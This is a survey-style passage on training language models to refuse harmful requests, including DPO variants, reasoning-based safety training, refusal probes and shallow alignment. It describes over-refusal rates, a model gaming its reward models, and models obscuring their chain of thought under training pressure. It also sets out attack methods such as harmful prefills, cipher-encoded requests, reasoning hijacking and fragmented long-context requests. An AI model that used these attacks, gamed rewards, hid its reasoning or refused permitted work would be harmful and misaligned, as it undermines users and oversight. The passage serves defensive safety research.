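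In the earlier example, at the β = 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.0006 as the refusal becomes 150 times less likely. If we leave out the harmful opening, DOOR's loss rises from 22.8 to 25.0, so training would discourage the change. This protection depends on β. At β = 0.1, the unlearning term can fall further, and DOOR's total loss would drop from 33.9 to 27.5.

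A second version, W-DOOR, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by a weight:

weight = ( probability under a safer model / probability under the original model )^(1/τ)

The safer model has already been trained with DPO. The main results used τ = 5, so if the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.64 and the original gives it 0.02, the ratio is 32 and the weight is 2. A token with the same probability under both models has a weight of 1. Training therefore puts more weight on the words that turn a response into a refusal than on the stock phrases around them.

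The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It on 400 hand-checked pairs of safe and harmful responses and 400 ordinary examples from Alpaca. They weighted the ordinary examples four times as heavily as the safety data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three types of attack. In the first, the response already begins with harmful text. The second is a conversation that gradually becomes more harmful, and the third adds a machine-optimised string to the prompt.

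| Model and training | Harmful opening | Long conversation | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 54.7 | 52.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama, SFT | 7.1 | 51.1 | 14.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama, DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 9.3 |
| Llama, W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, original | 34.6 | 55.4 | 19.0 |
| Gemma, SFT | 1.0 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemma, DPO | 6.0 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| Gemma, DOOR | 0.9 | 52.5 | 10.6 |
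| Gemma, W-DOOR | 0.5 | 34.7 | 10.3 |

DOOR clearly beat DPO on harmful openings, but so did SFT when its training data included the same kind of opening. Most of that advantage therefore comes from training on the refusal directly. The unlearning term seems to matter more against optimised strings, where SFT and DPO did about equally well and DOOR did better than both. Every method was still weak on long conversations. Each model was tested on only about 100 of these, so DOOR's lead over DPO on Llama amounts to three conversations. On Gemma, DOOR did worse than DPO.

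Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability of safe tokens after a harmful opening. As their argument predicts, it was lower after DPO than in the original model. The effect on over-refusal is harder to judge. They report refusal rates of about 40% to 46% on 350 safe prompts from XSTest, but XSTest contains only 250 safe prompts, so the figures may include prompts that the models were right to refuse.

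In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model often learns one response in a pair better than the other and overfits as a result. To correct this imbalance, their method adjusts how strongly training acts on each response.

### SafeDPO

DOOR changes the loss but still needs a harmful answer and a safe one for every prompt. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from helpfulness rankings, which can favour harmful answers, and corrects them with safety labels.

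They return to the strict goal that Dai and colleagues set aside, which allows no unsafe response to any prompt, and treat an unsafe response as having a score of minus infinity. The best policy then gives unsafe responses a probability of zero and ranks the rest by helpfulness as usual. A safe response must always beat an unsafe one, which leads to a simple rule for each pair:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
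- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

In theory, ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs has the same solution as the strict problem, as long as the original model has a reasonable chance of giving a safe response to each prompt.

SafeDPO then adds an offset, Δ, to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

L = −log σ( (score of safe response − score of unsafe response) − Δ )

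For all other pairs, Δ is zero. The main experiments used β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. The offset makes the push stronger and longer-lasting. It raises the multiplier w from 0.5 to almost 1 at the start of training, and w does not fall back to 0.5 until the gap between the log-probabilities has widened by 100. However, the offset doesn't prevent the refusal's own probability from falling. In the earlier example, the loss would still fall from 10.0 to 8.5.

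Kim and colleagues prove that the offset Δ leaves the ideal solution unchanged, since that solution already has an infinite gap. But *BSO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that the offset is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Both points can be true, because an offset may change how training proceeds without changing the ideal solution. In practice, varying Δ between 0 and 20 made little difference, but helpfulness fell at 50.

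The researchers compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF on a version of Alpaca-7B, using about 27,000 training pairs from the Safe RLHF project. According to a cost model, 97% of SafeDPO's responses were safe. Most of the benefit came from swapping the responses within pairs. DPO on the original helpfulness rankings gave 39% safe responses, and removing every pair with an unsafe preferred response raised this only to 51%. DPO on harmlessness rankings reached 77%, or 94% with the offset, but its responses were less helpful than SafeDPO's.

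Five people then labelled two responses from each model to each of 100 test questions. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. The difference in safety is about two responses in 200. The fine-tuned model that both started from was safe only 43% of the time but helpful 86.8% of the time, partly because the annotators were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness.

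The two methods differed more on XSTest. SafeDPO gave no harmful responses to the 200 unsafe prompts, whereas Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts (12.4%), and Safe RLHF refused eight (3.2%). Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals of safe prompts to its strict constraint, which makes the model cautious when a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one.

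The choice of judge can also reverse a result. Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3 when the researchers used scoring models very similar to the ones that had trained Safe RLHF. Other judges did not confirm that lead, which suggests that Safe RLHF had learned to exploit the scoring models used in its training. SafeDPO's results may be hard for other researchers to check. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that no public implementation was available, so its researchers rebuilt the method from the published description.

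### Three objectives on three models

These studies use different models and data, so their results don't show which objective is best. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem aimed for a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with matched settings and three different objectives: SFT, SFT on responses that contain reasoning about safety before the decision, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

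ORPO is a relative of DPO that adds a supervised term and drops the original model from the loss. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write it in a simplified form:

L = −log π_θ(r | x) − λ × log σ( log π_θ(r | x) − log π_θ(h | x) )

The first term increases the loss when the refusal becomes less likely. With λ = 0.1, the change in the earlier example would raise this loss from 20.5 to 25.0.

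The table's first two columns give the percentage of harmful prompts to which the model gave a harmful response. The first column covers 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and the second covers 420 requests from StrongREJECT, some direct and some disguised. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model refused.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Safe prompts refused |
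|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
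| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO resulted in the fewest harmful responses on all three models, although its lead over SFT with reasoning on StrongREJECT was too small to be meaningful for Qwen. The ORPO-trained models still refused about a third of the safe prompts. Plain SFT resulted in more harmful responses and more refusals of safe prompts than ORPO on every model.

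The comparison is less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues intended, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and so was trained on different data. The SFT runs used 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, while ORPO used a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails. Some of ORPO's advantage may therefore come from its data. The study also left out DPO, so it can't show whether ORPO's supervised term explains its advantage.

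Vennemeyer and colleagues did include DPO, but they measured how much safety a chat model loses when developers fine-tune it for harmless tasks. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time on average with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 9.1% with DPO. On engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, the success rates for the three objectives were within about a percentage point of one another. ORPO's safety benefit was larger in long training runs, but in short runs the model learned the maths more slowly with ORPO.

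On Gemma, adding reasoning to SFT produced the best balance between StrongREJECT and XSTest results, with 7.9% harmful responses and almost no over-refusal. Llama still refused 42.8% of safe prompts after the same training, and more than a third of WildJailbreak's disguised requests succeeded on each of the three models. The reasoning also makes each response longer, so generating it takes more compute.

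Nguyen and colleagues looked for three properties in the trained models: refusal that doesn't depend on a few internal components, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small changes. No objective produced all three. On 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Gemma also scored highest after plain SFT, which did the least to stop harmful answers.

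## Training models to reason before they refuse

Reasoning models routinely write a chain of thought, a passage that works through the request, before they answer. Training can target the reasoning, the decision that follows it, or both. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, adding reasoning to the supervised examples reduced harmful responses on StrongREJECT for all three models.

### What changes in the objective

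For a prompt x, the model writes reasoning s and then an answer y. The log-likelihood of the two together is

log π_θ(s, y | x) = log π_θ(s | x) + log π_θ(y | x, s)

Supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain both reasoning and an answer raises the probability of both. Reinforcement learning can score the answer alone, but it still changes the reasoning, because it raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring output. A developer can also score the reasoning directly.

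The probability of refusing is now an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(refusal | x) = Σ π_θ(s | x) × P(refusal | x, s)

Suppose a model, when it reasons about harmful prompts, recognises 70% of them as harmful. It refuses 95% of those it recognises and 10% of the rest, so it refuses about 70% overall. Raising recognition to 95% would lift refusals to about 91%, while making the model refuse every prompt it recognises as harmful would lift them only to 73%. The second change would matter more for a model that recognises nearly all harm but often complies anyway.

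### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) summarises a paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues on the safety training of the company's o-series reasoning models. The method has five steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Sort safety-related prompts by category and place the relevant part of the content policy in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. The model then writes its reasoning and an answer with the policy in view.
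3. Score the results with a judge, a reward model that can also read the policy, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
5. Apply reinforcement learning, with the same judge supplying the reward.

Step 4 teaches the model the policy. The reasoning in the examples refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model can assign that reasoning a high probability only if it has learned the rules. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the written principles shape the training data, but the model never trains on text that applies them before giving an answer.

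In an example from OpenAI, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, notes that the policy forbids helping people evade the law, and concludes that the code is an attempt to get around that policy. It then gives a one-line refusal.

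The judge in step 5 scores the answer but not the chain of thought. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that a model penalised for its reasoning might learn to hide it. Later methods score the chain of thought too, despite this risk.

In December 2024, OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at answering benign prompts from XSTest. These products differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), both GPT-4o and o1 were close to perfect on its standard refusal test, so the company added a harder set and toxic conversations from WildChat.

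The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that these tests used jailbreaks designed for models without this training, and that new attacks would target the chain of thought. He also argued that the method helps a model follow a written policy but can't correct a bad one, and that using a model to judge outputs during training could entrench early mistakes. OpenAI later kept the supervised and reinforcement learning stages for safe-completion training.

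Researchers soon adapted the supervised part for open models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SafeChain and STAR-1, which fine-tune models on harmful prompts paired with detailed reasoning and clear refusals. STAR-1 uses only about 1,000 examples. SafePath also fine-tunes reasoning models on safety data.

### AlphaAlign

Zhang and colleagues objected that such methods depend on handwritten policies and on the quality of reasoning that another model generates. They argued that pretraining already teaches a model to tell harmful requests from benign ones, and that reinforcement learning could bring out this knowledge. Their method, AlphaAlign, needs only prompts labeled as harmful or benign.

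A template tells the model to assess the safety of the request between one pair of tags and answer between another. If the request is unsafe, the answer should be something like "Sorry, I can't comply". The reward is

harmful prompt: R = a × F + b × V

benign prompt: R = a × F − b × V + H

F is 1 if the output has the right format, and V is 1 if the answer contains a refusal phrase. The weights a and b set how much each check counts. H is a bonus for helpfulness. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores the answers to benign prompts. An answer's bonus is how many standard deviations its score is above the average, or zero if the score is below the average or the answer is a refusal.

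Suppose both weights are 1 and every output has the right format. On a harmful prompt, a refusal earns 2 points and a harmful answer earns 1. On a benign prompt, a refusal earns nothing, so even a weak answer earns more. For example, if a group of four answers to a benign prompt gets helpfulness scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, their rewards are 1, 1, about 1.4 and about 2.3.

The reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning, and a response with nothing between the tags would pass the format check. Training improves the reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning leads to answers with higher rewards.

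The refusal check takes little compute but is crude. It searches for about 20 phrases, including "I cannot" and "I am not", so an answer that apologises and then gives harmful instructions can count as a refusal. A harmless explanation of why a request is dangerous earns no credit unless it contains one of the phrases.

Zhang and colleagues trained on about 3,000 harmful prompts, half of them reworded or disguised, and 3,000 benign prompts from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. They also included XSTest, with its safe prompts labelled benign. Fewer than 200 reinforcement learning steps produced large gains. In a separate experiment, they applied only the safety reward to a pretrained Qwen2.5-3B. The model began to recognise harmful prompts early in training, and its over-refusal kept falling after that.

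The table compares AlphaAlign with supervised fine-tuning on stock refusals (direct refusal) and on safety reasoning (SCoT). The first two numeric columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded for WildGuardTest, a fixed set of harmful prompts, and PAIR, which uses a second model to keep rewriting a prompt until it works. The last column gives the percentage of benign CoCoNot prompts the model answered.

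| Model and training | WildGuardTest | PAIR | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 31.6 | 67.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, direct refusal | 18.5 | 11.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCoT | 9.4 | 8.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 4.6 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, direct refusal | 3.8 | 7.6 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SCoT | 11.3 | 0.8 | 76.8 |
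| Llama-3.2-3B, AlphaAlign | 2.4 | 0.6 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 27.1 | 44.4 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct refusal | 3.6 | 0.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCoT | 2.5 | 0.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaAlign | 0.3 | 0.2 | 93.1 |

AlphaAlign made the two smaller models safer and more willing to answer benign prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model became safer but answered about 3 percentage points fewer benign prompts. With another method, which disrupts the internal activity behind harmful output, that model answered 98.9% of benign prompts, but the method was weaker against direct harmful requests.

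The attack figures may overstate how well AlphaAlign resists attacks, because the evaluation applied a refusal check before a safety classifier, and AlphaAlign had trained its models to pass that same check. AlphaAlign also didn't preserve general ability in every case. Accuracy on primary-school maths problems rose by 4.4 and 2.9 points for the Qwen models but fell by 8.3 for Llama.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

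Rewarding only the answer can make answers safer while making the reasoning worse. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaAlign to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that grades reasoning and answers separately. The share of safe answers rose from 85.1% to 97.1%, but the share of responses with sound safety reasoning fell from 38.4% to 15.1%.

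Their own method, SAVeR², splits the reward for harmful prompts into four parts:

R = R_assessment + R_content + R_consistency + R_usefulness

R_assessment is high when the reasoning explicitly assesses whether the request is safe, and R_content is high when neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful material. R_consistency rewards agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and R_usefulness rewards an answer that adds safe advice to a clear refusal. GPT-4o grades the responses using guidelines that another model writes for each prompt. On benign prompts, similar rewards favour reasoning that concludes the request is harmless and an answer that fulfils it.

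Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the model on 100 prompts from STAR-1 so that it starts with some safety reasoning. They then choose training prompts of moderate difficulty, because training cannot favour one response over another if every response to a prompt already earns full marks.

The method also tries to protect the model's ability at maths and coding. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for those other tasks. If their dot product is negative, the safety update would make the other tasks worse, so SAVeR² replaces g_s with

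g_s − ( g_s · g_r / |g_r|² ) × g_r

With g_s = (3, −2) and g_r = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The conflicting part is gone and the rest of the safety update remains. Removing the conflicting part prevents harm to the other tasks only when the steps are very small.

The next table gives results, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation. "Single reward" is reinforcement learning with one overall safety score for each response.

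| Training | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, Beyond Safe Answers | Sound reasoning, Beyond Safe Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1 | 71.8 | 24.6 |
| AlphaAlign | 86.6 | 78.1 | 13.0 |
| STAR-1 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 45.4 |
| Single reward | 92.0 | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| SAVeR² | 99.0 | 98.9 | 77.9 |

On Beyond Safe Answers, the single reward made answers almost as safe as SAVeR² did but barely improved the reasoning. The four-part reward therefore mainly changes how the model reaches a refusal. Removing the consistency reward lowered a combined score for sound reasoning and safe answers from 78.0 to 47.9. Removing the content reward reduced answer safety the most, with average safety on StrongREJECT falling from 99.6% to 78.2%.

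The SAVeR² figures above match those of a version trained without the rewards for benign prompts. That version refused an average of 47.7% of the benign prompts in three tests. Adding the rewards cut this to 22.3%, still well above the original model's 4.7%, and lowered safety on StrongREJECT to 96.5%. SAVeR²'s score on a coding benchmark also fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, although its average across five tests of general ability fell by less than a point.

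Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Sound reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0% and safe answers from 94.6% to 98.8%, which suggests that the approach also works on large models.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often a model's reasoning is safe but its answer isn't, or the reverse. They counted the reasoning as safe if at least one sentence cited the harm as a reason to refuse or change course, or if a safety classifier found nothing harmful in the whole passage. They used the same classifier to judge the answer.

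On StrongREJECT, the rate was 26.2% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, 5.8% for Gemma4-8B and zero for GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The more common mismatch was unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. This still matters when users can read the reasoning, which may contain the harmful details left out of the answer.

The rate usually rose when an attacker wrote the start of the model's reasoning, a technique called prefilling. It reached 37.4% for Gemma. Zhou and colleagues call such mismatches "deceptive safety alignment", but the measure doesn't show intent to deceive. Some mismatches may even be useful, because the model refuses after an attacker has steered its reasoning toward harm.

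Their remedy, SARA, uses reinforcement learning with this reward for harmful prompts:

R = ½ × R_reasoning × (1 − k/N) + ½ × R_answer

R_reasoning and R_answer are safety scores between 0 and 1. N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number before the first one in which the model recognises the harm and acts on it. If there is no such sentence, k equals N. For example, if N is 20, k is 5, the reasoning score is 0.8 and the answer score is 1, the reward is 0.8. With the same scores but no such sentence, the reward is 0.5. On benign prompts, the reward depends only on the answer and is higher the less it refuses.

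Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and added misleading prefilled reasoning to half of them. On an 8-billion-parameter model, SARA cut the mismatch rate under prefilling from 33.2% to 14.7%. RECAP, a similar method that rewards only the safety of the answer, lowered it to 29.1%. STAR-1 raised the rate to 45.3%, and SafePath raised it to 52.1%. These last two methods train on reasoning written in advance, which may not prepare a model to recover when its own reasoning starts badly.

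Without prefilling, SARA's mismatch rate was only slightly lower than RECAP's (3.6% compared with 3.7%), and it gave fewer safe answers (95.4% compared with 98.8%). Both methods were also weak against H-CoT, an attack built to hijack a model's safety reasoning. SARA answered safely only 52% of the time under this attack. Mowshowitz had expected attacks of this kind.

Unlike OpenAI's judge, SARA and SAVeR² both put direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which such pressure led models to obscure their reasoning. A model could learn to open with a sentence about harm only because it earns reward. SARA's results can't rule this out, because the same judge checks for such sentences in both training and evaluation.

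### Refusals that collapse before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for signs of refusal in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability of refusal:

P(refusal | h) = σ( w · h + b )

Here h is the hidden state, and w and b are learned during training. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, and it was more than 95% accurate on held-out ones. They then applied it throughout the reasoning of several models.

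In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose as the models reasoned about a harmful prompt and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the models often complied. Safer models showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the drop shrank and refusals became more common.

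Yin and colleagues interpret the early scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe's examples of refusal came from harmful prompts and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations, so the probe may partly detect harmful subject matter. If so, the early scores may show that the model detected harmful content, but not necessarily that it was going to refuse.

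Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads cut successful attacks to below 10%, which is good evidence that these heads affect the outcome. They don't consider this a practical fix, because a head may serve other purposes and standard software doesn't support the change.

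Instead they used the probe to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning, then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest drops. On JailbreakBench, a set of direct harmful requests, the attack success rate for two DeepSeek distillations fell from 32.0% to 5.0% and from 31.2% to 3.0%. Training on all the examples lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0% but reduced accuracy slightly more on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. STAR-1 also works with about 1,000 examples, so the selection method may not be the reason so few examples were enough. The main results include no test of over-refusal.

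### Harmful goals that the prompt never states

A model can't act on harm it fails to recognise. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the full request. One fragment might describe an action and another its target. The prompt ended with an instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the facts provided. In some tests, the researchers scattered the fragments through as many as 64,000 tokens of text from books.

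The table compares STAR-1 and SafePath on the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. It gives the percentage of safe responses when the request appeared in full and when the model had to infer it, and the percentage of benign XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Safe, request stated | Safe, request inferred | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
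| STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
| SafePath | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |

Neither safety-tuned model fulfilled a harmful request that was stated in full, but when the model had to infer the request, 45% of STAR-1's responses and 18% of SafePath's were unsafe. These rates are conservative, because a response counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it the maximum score of 5 for fulfilling the request, and confused or partial answers counted as safe.

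Missing the fragments does not fully explain the failures. When harmless goals were split up in the same way, GPT-oss-20B worked out the goal at least 95% of the time. At 64,000 tokens, it responded safely to only 40% to 53% of the harmful goals.

Fu and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would help. For GPT-oss-120B at 64,000 tokens, safe responses rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Separately, for GPT-oss-20B at 16,000 tokens, the share of responses that failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13.0% at high effort, while the reasoning became about 12 times as long. Yin and colleagues had found that refusals increased when they cut reasoning short, but their models already showed signs of recognising the harm. Longer reasoning seems most useful when the model still has to work out what the user wants.

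## Why refusal training changes mostly the first words of a response

A chat model that answers without reasoning first usually starts to refuse or comply within its first few tokens, and refusal training changes those tokens most. Qi and colleagues called this shallow alignment. If such a model's response doesn't begin with a refusal, it tends to continue without one, and later fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. A model that reasons before answering can spend hundreds of tokens working out whether a request is harmful.

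### What the first few tokens control

Qi and colleagues tested chat models on their set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

To test what such an opening does by itself, they took the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, started each response with a refusal phrase and let the model finish it. After "I apologize", the rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 14.4% for Llama and from 85.4% to 14.1% for Gemma. After "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

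The researchers collected harmful answers to the same instructions and, at every token, measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of each chat model and its pretrained version. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat model's predictions were much like the pretrained model's.

Ordinary tests can miss how little refusal training changes after the first words. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 50%, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 80% once that token is there. The whole answer then has a probability of 40%. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the probability of the whole answer drops to 0.08%, but a response that starts with that token still has an 80% chance of continuing with the rest of the harmful answer.

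Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on, so training still changes later tokens somewhat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluation, also notes that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and does not establish that post-training affects only style.

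Models can also still detect harm once a response is under way, but this doesn't normally make them refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models refused even deep into a harmful response if the marker that opens the assistant's turn was inserted at that point. The hidden states at that marker also separated harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly as the responses grew longer.

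### Why the gradient favours the opening

Supervised fine-tuning produces the largest gradients on the tokens that the model least expects. Suppose a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The logit error, which is the size of the gradient on that word's logit, is then 0.98. Once the model has read "I cannot help with", it may give "that" a probability of 0.95, which leaves an error of 0.05. The gradient is almost 20 times as large for the first word as for "that". As training makes the opening more likely, the error there shrinks, and learning slows before the later words have changed much.

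Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this argument into a theorem. They assume that for any small number ε, there is a position in the response after which the pretrained model always satisfies

P(actual next token | prompt and response so far) > 1 − ε

for refusals and harmful answers alike. The proof then has three steps:

1. Let A be the matrix of slopes that relate the next-token probabilities to the logits. If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, then the squared size of A is below 2ε.
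2. If the logits change no faster than some constant C as the weights change, the slope of the probabilities with respect to the weights is below C × √(2ε). With ε = 0.0001, that is 0.014 × C.
3. The gradients of SFT and DPO consist of such slopes, so late positions contribute little. A small training step leaves the late tokens almost as certain as before, and the same argument then applies to the next step.

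After training, the model's predictions late in a response therefore remain close to those of the pretrained model. If a response begins with enough harmful text, the model will continue it as the pretrained model would.

The assumption is much stronger than what the researchers measured. They used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to compute the probability of the actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off closer to 0.5 than to 1. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable, and treat the result as support for a softer version of the assumption. But with ε = 0.5, step 1 shows only that the squared size of A is below 1, which is true of any set of probabilities. With the same ε, the logit errors in the earlier example would differ by a factor of two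 instead of 20.

The theorem is also weaker for longer responses, because its bound on the combined late gradient grows with response length. It caps the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so it covers only training that moves the weights a short distance. It shows how shallow alignment can arise, but not how much of the observed pattern comes from this cause. Direct measurements are consistent with this explanation. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that went against its safety training, both the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

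Another, simpler cause is missing data. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers, but SFT on refusals never shows the model such answers, because people who write example refusals don't begin them with a harmful passage. In reinforcement learning, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward has almost nothing to penalise later in the response. Preference data can have the same bias. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the features that distinguish a preferred response are often in its early tokens.

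*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the RLHF gradient at each position equals the covariance between two quantities: the harm expected from the response, given the text up to and including that token, and the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely. This result doesn't depend on the text being predictable. At the start of a response, "Sure" might lead to an expected harm of 0.9 and "I" to 0.05, so the choice of token matters a lot. Twenty tokens into a refusal, the expected harm may be near zero whichever word comes next. When the next word doesn't change the expected harm, the covariance is zero, and so is the gradient. Young calls the point at which the harm is settled the "harm horizon".

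In November 2025, Bach and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on a token's position rather than its predictability. They argue that later tokens get a weaker gradient because they depend on longer chains of context, while early tokens gain influence because every later prediction depends on them. The first claim is doubtful, since a transformer, the type of network these models use, processes all the tokens of a training example in parallel through the same number of layers. Their main experiments also compare the models' outputs, not the gradients at each position. If position were the main obstacle, training a model to start refusing late in a response should be hard. Several methods do this with little difficulty by using a late token the model does not expect as the training target.

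### Refusals that follow a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues did this by changing only the training data. Their loss is

L(θ) = α × E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h₁…h_k) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log π_θ(y | x′) ]

where h₁…h_k are the first k tokens of a harmful answer to x, and the second term is the usual benign one. In half the examples k is 0, which gives ordinary refusal training. In the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. After 50 tokens of a harmful answer, the model gives "I cannot" a very low probability, so the logit error is close to 1 again, deep in the response. The examples read oddly, because a harmful sentence breaks off and a refusal begins. No human annotator would be likely to write one.

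The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, together with benign ones. When a response already began with five harmful tokens, the share of harmful results fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 harmful tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Other types of attack also succeeded less often, although one still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The quality of the model's answers fell only slightly, with judges preferring them to an older OpenAI model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. Because Meta had not published its own safety training, the researchers added these examples to a finished chat model, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if a developer used them from the start. DOOR, the two-term method from Zhao and colleagues, also uses openings of this kind in training.

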